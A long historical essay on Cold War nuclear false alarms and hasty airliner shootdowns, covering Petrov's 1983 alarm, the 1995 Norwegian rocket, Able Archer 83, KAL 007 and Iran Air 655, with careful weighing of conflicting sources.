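Petrov was a 44-year-old software engineer who spent most of his time refining Oko's programs and also took regular twelve-hour shifts in command. On this night he was covering for a sick colleague, according to Chatham House. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he described a howling siren and a red screen showing the word "launch". The system rated the warning's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second launch, then three more, and the message changed to "missile strike". According to the American newspaper Sun Journal, some 120 technicians and officers in the hall below jumped up and looked towards him, and he told them over the intercom to sit down and get back to work.

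Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* gives the number of missiles as Petrov's main reason for disbelief. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be massive, because it would have to cripple the Soviet Union, and five missiles could not do that. He also distrusted the warning system, which had been in service for only nine months and whose faults he knew firsthand. The strength of the alert made him suspicious too, because each detection had to pass 28 or 29 automatic checks and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all in those conditions.

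Petrov told the Associated Press that the ground radars had not confirmed a launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). This was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. If the radars gave fifteen minutes' warning of a thirty-minute flight, they could not have detected real missiles until about halfway through. He had roughly ten minutes to decide, so the radars would have shown nothing in that time even if the attack had been real.

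The crew also checked the satellite's pictures. Podvig writes that these did not confirm a launch, but Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented a visual check. The pictures were evidence against an attack only if Podvig is right.

Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. He told David Hoffman, the Washington Post reporter whose interviews the most careful accounts rely on, that he had "a funny feeling in my gut" (*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Peace Magazine, 2000). He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right.

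Popular accounts often misreport Petrov's telephone call. The BBC article opens by saying that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but later describes the call. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, criticised a History Channel documentary for implying that a warning from Petrov would have triggered a counter-strike. Soviet leaders would have made that decision, presumably using more than one source. Petrov had no launch button, and his centre's role was to assess satellite warnings for the commanders above it.

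Petrov's retellings differ in small ways. He told the Sun Journal that he was not sweating but had "legs of cotton", while South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* quotes him as saying he was "drenched in sweat". Soviet officials kept the alarm secret until the early 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, the former commander of the missile-defence forces, disclosed it. Petrov recalled that Votintsev praised him at first, but that investigators pressed him about gaps in his logbook and he was reprimanded for them. He thought that honouring him would have meant blaming the eminent scientists who had designed the system. The Soviet Union apparently still corrected the fault. From 1984 it kept a satellite over the Atlantic that viewed the missile fields from a different angle, so that glare could not affect both views at once.

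### If Petrov had confirmed the attack

Petrov probably could not have kept the warning from his superiors, because the computer seems to have sent it to the General Staff automatically. His report gave them his view of an alarm they already had. In a 2022 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig counts at least three command centres above Petrov's that would have assessed the alarm, and he is certain that somebody at one of them would have recognised the mistake. In his 2025 paper he calls this only likely, which is as much as the evidence supports.

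Earlier warnings, which reached the General Staff fairly regularly, suggest that he is right. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East, showing a senior party official how the system worked, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles would have landed. In March 1979 a computer treated as real an American missile's path that operators used for calibration. Podvig reports that nobody started the launch procedure on either occasion. But relations with the United States were less tense then than in 1983, and in the Chinese case officers had little time to spare.

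If everyone above Petrov had believed the alarm, the country's leaders might have sent the preliminary command, which connects the channels for a launch order. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited in 2001, explains that the command can also authorise a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if the post has lost contact with the leadership and sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory. This arrangement was meant to reassure leaders who feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond. They had less reason to hurry if somebody else could retaliate after their deaths.

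At this stage, a false alarm would not have led to a launch, because the General Staff would have waited for explosions that never came.

Sending the preliminary command would still have been risky. The command removes the physical obstacle to a launch, leaving only rules and judgement to prevent one. An adversary may also interpret a move to high alert as willingness to attack, according to the 2001 chapter.

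### Did the Soviet Union plan to launch on warning?

Podvig's reconstruction assumes that Soviet leaders would have waited. The National Security Archive (2025) published a declassified CIA report on how Warsaw Pact officers expected a nuclear war to begin. The Archive interprets the report as showing that the Soviet Union did have a doctrine of launch on warning. Blair wrote in 2014 that the Soviets had adopted the doctrine following the American lead. Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, also lists launch on warning among the three types of nuclear strike that emerged from the Cold War. Dvorkin is a retired Russian general, so his evidence deserves some weight.

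Part of the disagreement may come from translation. In Russian, a *vstrechnyy udar* is a strike launched before the enemy's warheads land, and an *otvetnyy udar* is launched after the attack. The *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* falls between them, and the Soviet official Khromov defined it as a strike ordered after the first explosions. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, writers often use this third term for launch on warning, which is a mistake if Khromov was right. Podvig's 2001 book named launch on warning as the main Soviet option, and Khromov corrected this in notes on a copy of the Russian edition.

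Translation does not explain all the contrary evidence. In his article, Dvorkin urges both presidents to give up strikes based on information from early-warning systems, which clearly means launch on warning. But he was writing about policy in 2015, and his list does not cover what Soviet officers would have done in 1983.

The CIA report relies heavily on secret Warsaw Pact military writings. The National Security Archive quotes it as describing "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". Pre-emption goes further than launch on warning, because it means striking before the enemy has fired. According to the report, Soviet forces would do this when they judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons, probably at the height of a crisis or a war in Europe. Officers who accepted that doctrine could still have distrusted a warning of five missiles in peacetime. The report is harder to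 reconcile with Podvig's claim that retaliation was the only mission of the Soviet strategic forces.

Podvig's evidence has weaknesses. He relies largely on Khromov and on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces, both of whom described the system after the Cold War. He also concedes that the system was technically capable of launch on warning. Under pressure, leaders could therefore have abandoned their practice of waiting for explosions. The main reason to think they would have kept to it is that the radars could not check a satellite warning until about fifteen minutes before impact, and Podvig thinks launching so hastily would have been extremely risky.

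For an alarm like Petrov's, Podvig's account is more convincing. Khromov and Yarynich knew how the command system worked, whereas the CIA's analysts had to infer Soviet intentions from military writings. Even under a launch-on-warning policy, the alarm might not have led to war that night. According to the 2001 chapter, leaders could order a launch only after a formal "missile attack" signal, which required radar to confirm any launch detected by satellite. The chapter draws on few sources, so this rule is uncertain too.

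| When Soviet leaders would have launched | What could have followed if Petrov had confirmed the attack |
|---|---|
| On satellite data alone | A launch within half an hour, if the higher command centres and the leaders all believed him |
| On satellite and radar data | A wait of about fifteen minutes, until the radars showed no missiles |
| Only after nuclear explosions | A preliminary command, then a wait for explosions that never came |

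Petrov's judgement would have been decisive only if Soviet leaders had been willing to act on satellite data alone. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the warning that night.

The best reason to doubt this reassuring conclusion is the timing of the alarm. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) recounts that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had called President Reagan insane and a liar. Chatham House argues that fear of an American attack made the warning more believable than it would have been at other times. That may be true of Petrov's superiors, though Petrov himself still thought a sudden attack unlikely. Andropov also recognized the danger of a mistake. According to the National Security Archive, he had warned the American envoy Averell Harriman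 in June that "miscalculation" was bringing the two countries close to a "dangerous 'red line'".

Andropov was seriously ill by then and died the following February. The conference call would probably have had to include him, and he could not have ordered a launch alone. If the General Staff was going to wait for explosions, a delay in reaching him would have mattered little. If it was going to launch on warning, his absence might have prevented a decision or left a few frightened ministers and generals to make one without him.

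Petrov's report made it easier for everyone above him to reach the right conclusion. It probably reduced the risk of war only slightly, but he had no way of knowing that. It also took courage, because Oko's designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the warnings.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

A real rocket caused the false alarm of 25 January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from Andøya, an island in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much larger than any previously launched from the site. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) reports that to officers at the Olenegorsk radar, in north-western Russia, its altitude and range looked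 much like those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. One fear was that a single warhead might disable Russian radars with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack.

On 21 December 1994 Norway's foreign ministry wrote to neighbouring states, including Russia, to announce the launch, giving the site, the expected impact areas and a period from 15 January to 10 February. The radar crew apparently never saw the letter. Chatham House reports one claim that the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the General Staff and another that it got lost in the post. Even if the crew had read it, they would not have known which day to expect the rocket. Russia and the United States had an agreement to notify each other of missile launches, but it did not cover scientific rockets, and Russia had no similar arrangement with Norway. Norway changed its notification procedures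 afterwards.

Accounts of the reaction in Moscow vary widely. FAS's *Strategic Command and Control* says that President Boris Yeltsin and the other holders of nuclear briefcases followed the flight on their terminals while the strategic forces received a signal to raise their readiness. It says they realised their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before they would have had to decide on a response. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, adds that submarine commanders received orders to prepare for combat. NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* says that Yeltsin disbelieved the warning and decided to stand down.

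Yeltsin encouraged these stories. According to the Nuclear Museum, he told reporters the next day that he had used his "little black case" for the first time. The case, called Cheget, is a terminal that connects the president with the military leadership and lets him authorise a launch. Yarynich explained that the president cannot fire missiles with it, because a launch also requires the General Staff and the crews.

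Podvig doubts that anyone activated the briefcases that day. He has found no disinterested and knowledgeable source who confirms it, and has some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Chatham House mentions a version in which officials staged the demonstration to let Yeltsin show that his forces were ready. In the first news report, the Interfax agency announced that Russian missile defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had none in the region. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

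A former CIA official called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", according to Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020). The same article cites a former Russian diplomat who said the alarm reached Yeltsin's briefcase but officials quickly saw their mistake. Former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". His description fits the evidence better than the more dramatic ones.

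The claim that Russia was two minutes from a decision assumes that it would have launched on warning. If the General Staff intended to wait for an explosion, it had no such deadline. At most, the leaders could have sent the preliminary command, and Podvig notes that there is no account of their doing so. They also had good reason to doubt the alarm, since there was only one rocket, relations with Washington were friendly, and Russia's satellites were working and covered the American missile fields. The alarm was probably much closer to routine than to catastrophe, though losing the same letter in 1983 could have done more harm.

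In the years that followed, Russian officers had less to check a warning against. In 1997 the defence minister, Igor Rodionov, wrote to Yeltsin that nobody could guarantee the reliability of the nuclear control systems. By February 1999 only three early-warning satellites were active, and those in elliptical orbits could not watch for launches during two periods a day, one nearly six hours long. Podvig described this to the Washington Post in remarks quoted in *Discussion on the Current Status of Russian Early Warning System*, from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT.

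Russia may also have become less willing to wait. In 2024 it expanded its conditions for possible nuclear use to include "reliable data" on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or other air and space weapons. Under the text, the attack need not be nuclear. Podvig warns that a move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

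## Able Archer 83 and the alert that was not matched

In early November 1983, five weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO staff were rehearsing the release of nuclear weapons when Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert and began to arm aircraft. American officers detected only part of this activity. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, advised his commander not to raise the readiness of American aircraft. He later learned that the Soviet preparations had gone further than he had realized, and wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known.

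### What was new in the exercise

Able Archer was an annual command-post exercise, in which headquarters practised sending and receiving orders while most forces stayed where they were. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a longer series of manoeuvres in which troops did move. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) describes the 1983 scenario, in which Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. In the scenario, NATO replied with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on East European cities. When these failed to stop the advance, it launched an all-out attack.

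For Able Archer 83, NATO substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, according to a March 1984 report by British intelligence officers quoted by the National Security Archive. In earlier years, the exercise's imaginary forces had started at General Alert, the highest level. In 1983, messages sent beforehand moved them there in stages from normal readiness. These changes would have made the exercise sound much more like a real approach to war to anyone listening.

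*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists other features that Soviet observers might have misread. During Autumn Forge, 170 flights under radio silence brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. Some aircraft reportedly taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Nate Jones and Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, argued about such details in an exchange of letters, *War Scare* (Jones and Barrass, 2017). Barrass objected that nobody had said when the dummy warheads were used, so they might have belonged to a different exercise. They also disagreed about when Able Archer began. Jones said 7 November, while Barrass said 2 November, with only the nuclear part starting on the 7th.

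Miles writes that the White House kept President Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal. His source is a 1989 interview with Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser in 1983. But McFarlane told the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which investigated the episode in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), that he could not remember hearing about Able Archer while in office. It is therefore doubtful that anyone took this precaution.

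### What Perroots was asked and what he knew

Perroots wrote his account in January 1989, when he was retiring as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The State Department published it in 2021 in *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV*. On the morning of 5 November 1983, he read a National Security Agency report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert since the evening of 2 November. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it at thirty minutes' readiness to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If the order covered every regiment there, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

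One squadron, at Neuruppin, asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the ground crews were loading a real war load, a combination of weapons they had never loaded before. It is unclear whether Perroots had this detail before he spoke to his commander, General Billy Minter.

Perroots told Minter that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots answered that they would watch carefully but the evidence was insufficient. Jones and colleagues describe the decision as Perroots's. But Minter had discretion to order an alert, according to a CIA reply to Perroots reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021). Perroots could only advise, so Minter deserves some of the credit for asking first and taking the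 advice.

The rest of the picture took two years to arrive.

| Date | What American intelligence learned |
|---|---|
| 5 November 1983 | Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were on alert, some of them armed |
| About 9 November 1983 | Fully armed MiG-23 fighters were on alert at an East German base, and Soviet units had stopped flying about a week earlier |
| 2 December 1983 | The whole Soviet 4th Air Army had been on alert, including "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons" |
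| Autumn 1985 | According to a KGB defector, officers in Moscow had expected a Western attack under cover of Able Archer |

A stand-down, or halt in routine flying, leaves an air force with more aircraft ready for combat. Americans missed the Soviet stand-down because it ran into a weekend and then the Soviet holiday of 7 November, when they expected little flying anyway.

The order to the 4th Air Army came from Marshal Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet Air Forces. Perroots could not have known of it in time, because the secret source that revealed it did not report immediately. Even a prompt report might not have reached him, because the main intelligence centre for the American air forces in Germany did not then receive electronic messages classified that highly.

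### How one alert could have answered another

Perroots ended his memorandum by asking what might have happened if the Americans had begun a precautionary alert instead of waiting for more information.

1. NATO headquarters rehearse the move to nuclear war, while American bases simulate arming their aircraft.
2. Soviet commanders suspect that the exercise may hide a real attack, so they arm aircraft and stop routine flights.
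3. American intelligence detects the armed aircraft, and the American commander arms his own as a precaution.
4. Soviet observers see simulated preparations turn into real ones, as they would if the exercise had been a cover.
5. Moscow alerts more forces and moves nuclear weapons to the units that would fire them.
6. Each side takes the other's precautions as proof of hostile intent, and commanders begin to fear that they will lose their forces if they wait.

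The first step took place when Soviet units armed aircraft and stopped flying, though historians dispute why they did so. Jones and colleagues report that Soviet helicopters also carried nuclear weapons from storage to delivery units, so part of the fifth step seems to have happened without any American provocation. The third step did not happen, because Minter accepted Perroots's advice.

The timing could have made an American alert look worse than it was. During the exercise, American units were simulating a NATO readiness level called State Orange. Perroots later learned that analysts in Moscow had predicted a Western attack would start from that level.

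Everything after the third step is conjecture. Perroots wrote that he did not know how close to war the two sides had come, "or even if that was a possibility at all". The pattern is like July 1914, when each government's preparations hurried the others. But an alert in 1983 would not have led to war automatically, because Soviet aircraft could stay armed on the ground for a week and then return to normal, a pause that Germany's mobilisation plan of 1914 did not allow.

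### Whether Soviet leaders feared an attack

In 1990, after interviewing more than 75 American and British officials, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Soviet leaders had thought an American first strike was becoming more likely, perhaps under cover of an exercise. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and that some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or counter-attack a NATO strike. Jones also reads the alert as a sign of real fear.

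Miles disagrees. He found no sign in East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records that leaders expected an attack or considered striking first. An East German military report written before the exercise shows detailed knowledge of its script and attributes the rehearsal of nuclear war to the aims of the exercise rather than to NATO's view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak report on Able Archer is barely more than a page long. When the Soviet leadership met on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters, and Mikhail Gorbachev, then one of its members, later said that the exercise had never come to its attention.

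Andropov was too ill to attend such meetings, so his advisers could have discussed the danger at his bedside and left no minutes. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits, and that several men who would have known of such talks later denied there had been a war scare. Denials by former officials are not conclusive, but it would be strange for so many to forget or hide the same crisis when they spoke freely about the airliner shot down two months earlier.

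Much of the argument concerns Operation RYaN, a Soviet intelligence programme whose name comes from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Agents were supposed to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike, such as unusually full car parks at the White House, large blood drives, museums moving their treasures and the mass slaughter of livestock. The KGB wanted a computer to combine this information and warn the leadership in time.

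The claim that RYaN nearly led to war originated with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its foreign posts an urgent telegram reporting an alert at American bases and suggesting that a countdown to a first strike might have begun. Nobody has found this telegram in an archive, and KGB officers who served in Washington did not remember it. Gordievsky knew nothing of the Soviet air alert, so his story and the American intercepts are separate evidence. The case for a scare therefore has more support than Miles allows when he traces almost all of it to Gordievsky.

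Miles has strong evidence that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. It is hard to believe that Soviet leaders would have started a war because of warnings from a system that its designers did not yet trust.

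RYaN could still have spread alarm, because agents could send reports without a finished computer. By February 1983 the KGB had given instructions to some foreign posts, which had to pass on alarming information even when they doubted it. Gordievsky thought some of the London post's reports that summer might have added to Moscow's anxiety, though he had never believed in the threat.

The air alert is the hardest evidence for Miles to explain. He argues that it ended on 9 November, the day the scenario reached nuclear use. An attack hidden inside the exercise would have been most likely then, so frightened commanders would hardly have relaxed that day. Uncertain dates weaken this otherwise powerful argument. Barrass puts the start of the nuclear part on 7 November, and Miles himself elsewhere dates that part to 7–11 November. According to the board, ordinary Soviet flights did not resume until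 after 10 November.

Miles also suggests that the alert was partly meant to show Washington that Soviet forces were ready. The alert's secrecy counts against this, since the Americans took about a week to notice the flight stand-down and a month to learn of the 4th Air Army's nuclear preparations. More convincingly, some intelligence officials told the board that Soviet commanders were quietly preparing to meet an attack while trying not to raise tension.

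American analysts had concluded in May 1984 that Moscow could not have expected an attack, since it had put only selected air units on alert. The board objected that when these analysts had no information about a unit, they seemed to have assumed that its readiness had not changed. Perroots made the same criticism, and thought that confidence in detecting any wider alert might be "whistling through the graveyard".

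The Eastern archives are also incomplete. The KGB's files remain largely closed, and Czechoslovak or East German officers might not have known what the Soviet General Staff feared. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, its deputy chief in 1983, dismissed Gordievsky's story, arguing that the General Staff would not have shared such secrets with a KGB officer posted abroad. It may have been just as reluctant to share them with allies. One Soviet source does suggest real concern. In a February 1984 article in a confidential military journal, a Colonel Levadov wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises had been difficult to distinguish from preparations for large-scale aggression. The National Security Archive cites this as evidence of fear, though an officer could also have written it to justify a larger budget or more vigilance.

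On this evidence, Soviet leaders probably did not think an attack was under way, and nobody has shown that they planned a pre-emptive strike. But some air commanders may have feared an attack, or at least thought it prudent to prepare for one, and escalation could have begun with them. If both air forces had loaded nuclear weapons, an accident on a runway or a clash between aircraft near the border could have created a crisis that neither government wanted. The records that might show how much freedom local Soviet commanders had at the time are still secret.

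Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's findings but asks how severe a test the exercise was. Warsaw Pact officers knew about it in advance and had watched similar ones every year. Their calm is therefore weak evidence of how they would have reacted to something unexpected, such as a real American alert during the exercise.

### The pages removed in 2025

In 2025 the State Department republished its volume without the fifteen pages that contained Perroots's memorandum and related documents. The National Security Archive had asked for a copy of the original memorandum, and the CIA had refused. A judge accepted that the agency "was not properly involved in the document's disclosure", and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2024. According to the Archive, neither court mentioned removing the published text. The State Department gave no public notice of the change and told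 the Washington Post that it did not have to. The Archive posted the missing pages online in November 2025.

The removal doesn't make the memorandum less credible, because the courts considered whether the government had to release a document and did not rule on whether Perroots was right. But the published text is a transcript with some passages blacked out, and outsiders cannot compare it with the original. Someone who consults only the current edition will not find his account of the nuclear preparations.

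The missing pages also contained evidence against an alarming view. The CIA's reply acknowledged "a worrisome episode" but argued that Perroots had no new data that would change the agency's broad conclusions. In another removed document, McFarlane recalled in 1988 that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be afraid. Reagan was more sympathetic in his diary on 18 November 1983, writing that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention.

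### Restraint without the full picture

The board called Perroots's recommendation "fortuitous, if ill-informed", as Jones and colleagues quote it. Its members thought the officers in charge had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what changes in Soviet military thinking might mean. This is slightly unfair to Perroots, who told Minter that the Soviet alert was probably a reaction to the exercise, which is still the most likely explanation. Asking for more evidence before arming aircraft was also a sensible rule that another officer could have followed.

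Perroots did not know how far the Soviet preparations had gone or what Soviet officers might fear. A report that an entire air army was preparing nuclear weapons would have strengthened the case for getting American aircraft ready, while knowing that the KGB was looking for an attack hidden in an exercise would have strengthened the case for taking no action. If he had received only the report, he might have given worse advice than he did knowing neither.

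Perroots's advice acted as a brake by preventing a step towards higher readiness, but he might have advised differently if intelligence had reached him faster. After the exercise, he arranged for the centre in Germany to receive the highly classified messages it had been missing, so the next officer in his position would be more likely to see evidence of nuclear preparations as they happened. The CIA's reply noted his concern that such an officer, even with better intelligence, might recommend an alert with "serious escalatory consequences" unless Washington also supplied a timely judgement of Soviet intentions.

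The board wanted intelligence analysts to set out each plausible explanation of an adversary's behaviour, estimate how likely it was, and assess the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 90 per cent chance that the Soviet alert was propaganda and a 10 per cent chance that it reflected real fear. Suppose also that wrongly rejecting the propaganda explanation would cause 5 units of harm, and wrongly rejecting the fear explanation would cause 100. The fear explanation would deserve more attention despite being less likely, because the expected harm from rejecting it is 10 units (0.1 × 100), against 4.5 (0.9 × 5) for propaganda.

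This method would not always have led Minter to do nothing. If the Soviet Union had been about to attack, leaving American aircraft unarmed on their bases could have been disastrous. But it would have shown that an alert also carried risks, which an officer thinking only about surprise attack could easily overlook. Perroots also proposed the simpler remedy of moving the annual exercise away from the 7 November holiday, so that a halt in Soviet flying would be easier to recognise.

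## Civil airliners shot down in haste, 1983 to 2020

General Minter could wait for better intelligence in November 1983 because nothing forced him to act that day. The people who shot down three airliners between 1983 and 2020 believed they had only minutes or seconds to act. Each time, a check that should have stopped them failed.

### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983, a few weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner Flight 007 after it strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin. The Boeing 747 was flying from Alaska to Seoul with 269 people aboard. It was 360 miles off its scheduled course, according to *Closing the File on Flight 007* (Sayle, 1993). *30 years after the cold war tragedy of flight 007* (The Moscow Times, 2013) reports that United Nations investigators blamed both Soviet air defences and a catastrophic error on the flight deck.

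The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began investigating the shooting down of the Korean Airlines Boeing 747 in 1983, but could not finish until Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, released the flight recorders. Its findings appeared in *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation Regarding the Shooting Down* (1993). ICAO's council released the report without endorsing it, according to a British diplomatic telegram, UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993). The report is still strong evidence because the investigators had transcripts of what Soviet officers said to one another on the night of the shootdown.

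At 17:53 GMT, before any pilot had reported seeing the aircraft, Soviet commanders told ground controllers to treat it as a combat target and destroy it if it violated the border. Their plots already marked it as a single military aircraft. The commanders warned controllers not to bring fighters up directly behind it because they assumed it had a tail cannon, which no airliner has. Someone suggested that four vapour trails would mean an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane. A Boeing 747 also has four engines, so counting the trails could not have distinguished the two.

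Doubt slowed the commanders at first. At 18:09 they ordered the aircraft's destruction, then immediately told the controller to wait until it crossed the border, because some of them worried about firing over the high seas. At 18:17 an officer said it might be a passenger plane. The others were unsure whether it was showing lights, and someone confirmed the order to destroy it, saying that without lights it could not be a passenger plane. A minute later the fighter pilot, Gennady Osipovich, reported that the aircraft's navigation lights and flashing beacon were on. His report removed the commanders' stated reason for ruling out a passenger plane, though it did not prove the aircraft was civilian.

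Ground control now told Osipovich to flash his lights, force the intruder to land and fire a warning burst from his cannon. He reported flashing his lights and firing the burst. Nothing on the cockpit recording suggests that the Korean crew noticed. They had been chatting with the crew of another Korean airliner a few minutes earlier, and shortly after 18:20 they began a 2,000-foot climb. The airliner slowed as it climbed, and Osipovich overshot it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* quotes him complaining that the order to fire should have come earlier, because he was already alongside. The command repeated the order at 18:22, and he fired two missiles about three minutes later.

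The check was visual identification by a pilot. It failed partly because the night was dark, but mainly because the commanders had set themselves a deadline. The investigators concluded that time became the main concern as the airliner approached the far coast of Sakhalin, so nobody tried exhaustively to identify it, although some doubt remained. The deadline had little to do with safety, since an aircraft on its way out was becoming less of a threat to the island. The 17:53 order had also made crossing the border a sufficient reason to fire, but the investigators could not establish whether Flight 007 was inside Soviet airspace when the missiles reached it.

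### Iran Air 655

ICAO tightened its rules on intercepting airliners after 1983, but the rules could not protect Iran Air Flight 655 because no fighter was there to identify it by sight. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot it down over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, during a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, reported in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He had the ship's data tapes, which recorded what its Aegis combat system was tracking and which buttons the operators pressed. His team were American officers examining their own navy, so their findings against the crew deserve more trust than those that excuse it.

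The rules made it easy to fire. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked another American warship, the USS Stark, in May 1987, the navy stressed to its captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Local directives required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until someone found a reason to reclassify it. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, afterwards ordered this directive corrected.

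The crew also expected an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civil aircraft, and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack over the American holiday weekend. When the airliner took off, the Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats that had fired on its helicopter. One of the ship's guns jammed, and it turned so hard at 30 knots to aim the other that equipment fell over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directed the fighting.

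The airline timetable or the airliner's transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code, might have identified the airliner. The identification supervisor consulted the timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late and matched no scheduled departure. Throughout its flight, the airliner sent a code of the kind that civil aircraft use, but the supervisor briefly saw a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left his equipment trained on the airfield for almost ninety seconds while the airliner flew on, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screens that everyone could see.

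The third check was a radio warning. The Vincennes crew called the aircraft repeatedly on the military and civilian distress frequencies, and when nobody replied, the silence looked like hostile intent. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the distress channel.

People did hesitate. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight, and Captain William Rogers, who commanded the ship, raised a hand to show that he had heard. Rogers had told his superior that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. The superior had no time to verify Rogers's information, but agreed on condition that Rogers warn the aircraft first. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm the aircraft was a fighter. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate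 about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft harmless. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship, but he also considered the lack of radar signals and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships.

In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, he heard that the aircraft was descending towards him, but it never stopped climbing. The tapes and the crew's testimony differ widely.

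| Moment | Altitude that a crew member remembered | Altitude that the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles away | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| Shortly before launch | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,000 feet, climbing |
| Missile launch, at 10 nautical miles | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet |
| Impact | 7,000 feet | 13,500 feet |

Some of these memories may come from a few seconds later. Fogarty calculated that the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit it. This cannot explain the crew's reports before the launch. Most of those came from one petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, who called out updates at every gap in the conversation and was eventually shouting. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have read out only the range, which was falling, and that listeners took it for altitude. The petty officer might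 also have confused the two numbers on his display.

A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist offered a broader explanation, which the U.S. Department of Defense report adopted, concluding that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". The coordinator was sure that he was watching an F-14 attack, so he may have unconsciously altered what he saw to fit, an error the report calls "scenario fulfillment". The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and were interpreting the event in hindsight, so their diagnosis is plausible but not directly proven. Unlike the mixed-up numbers, it does explain why several people made or accepted the same mistake, although they were listening to the same voice and may not have made it independently.

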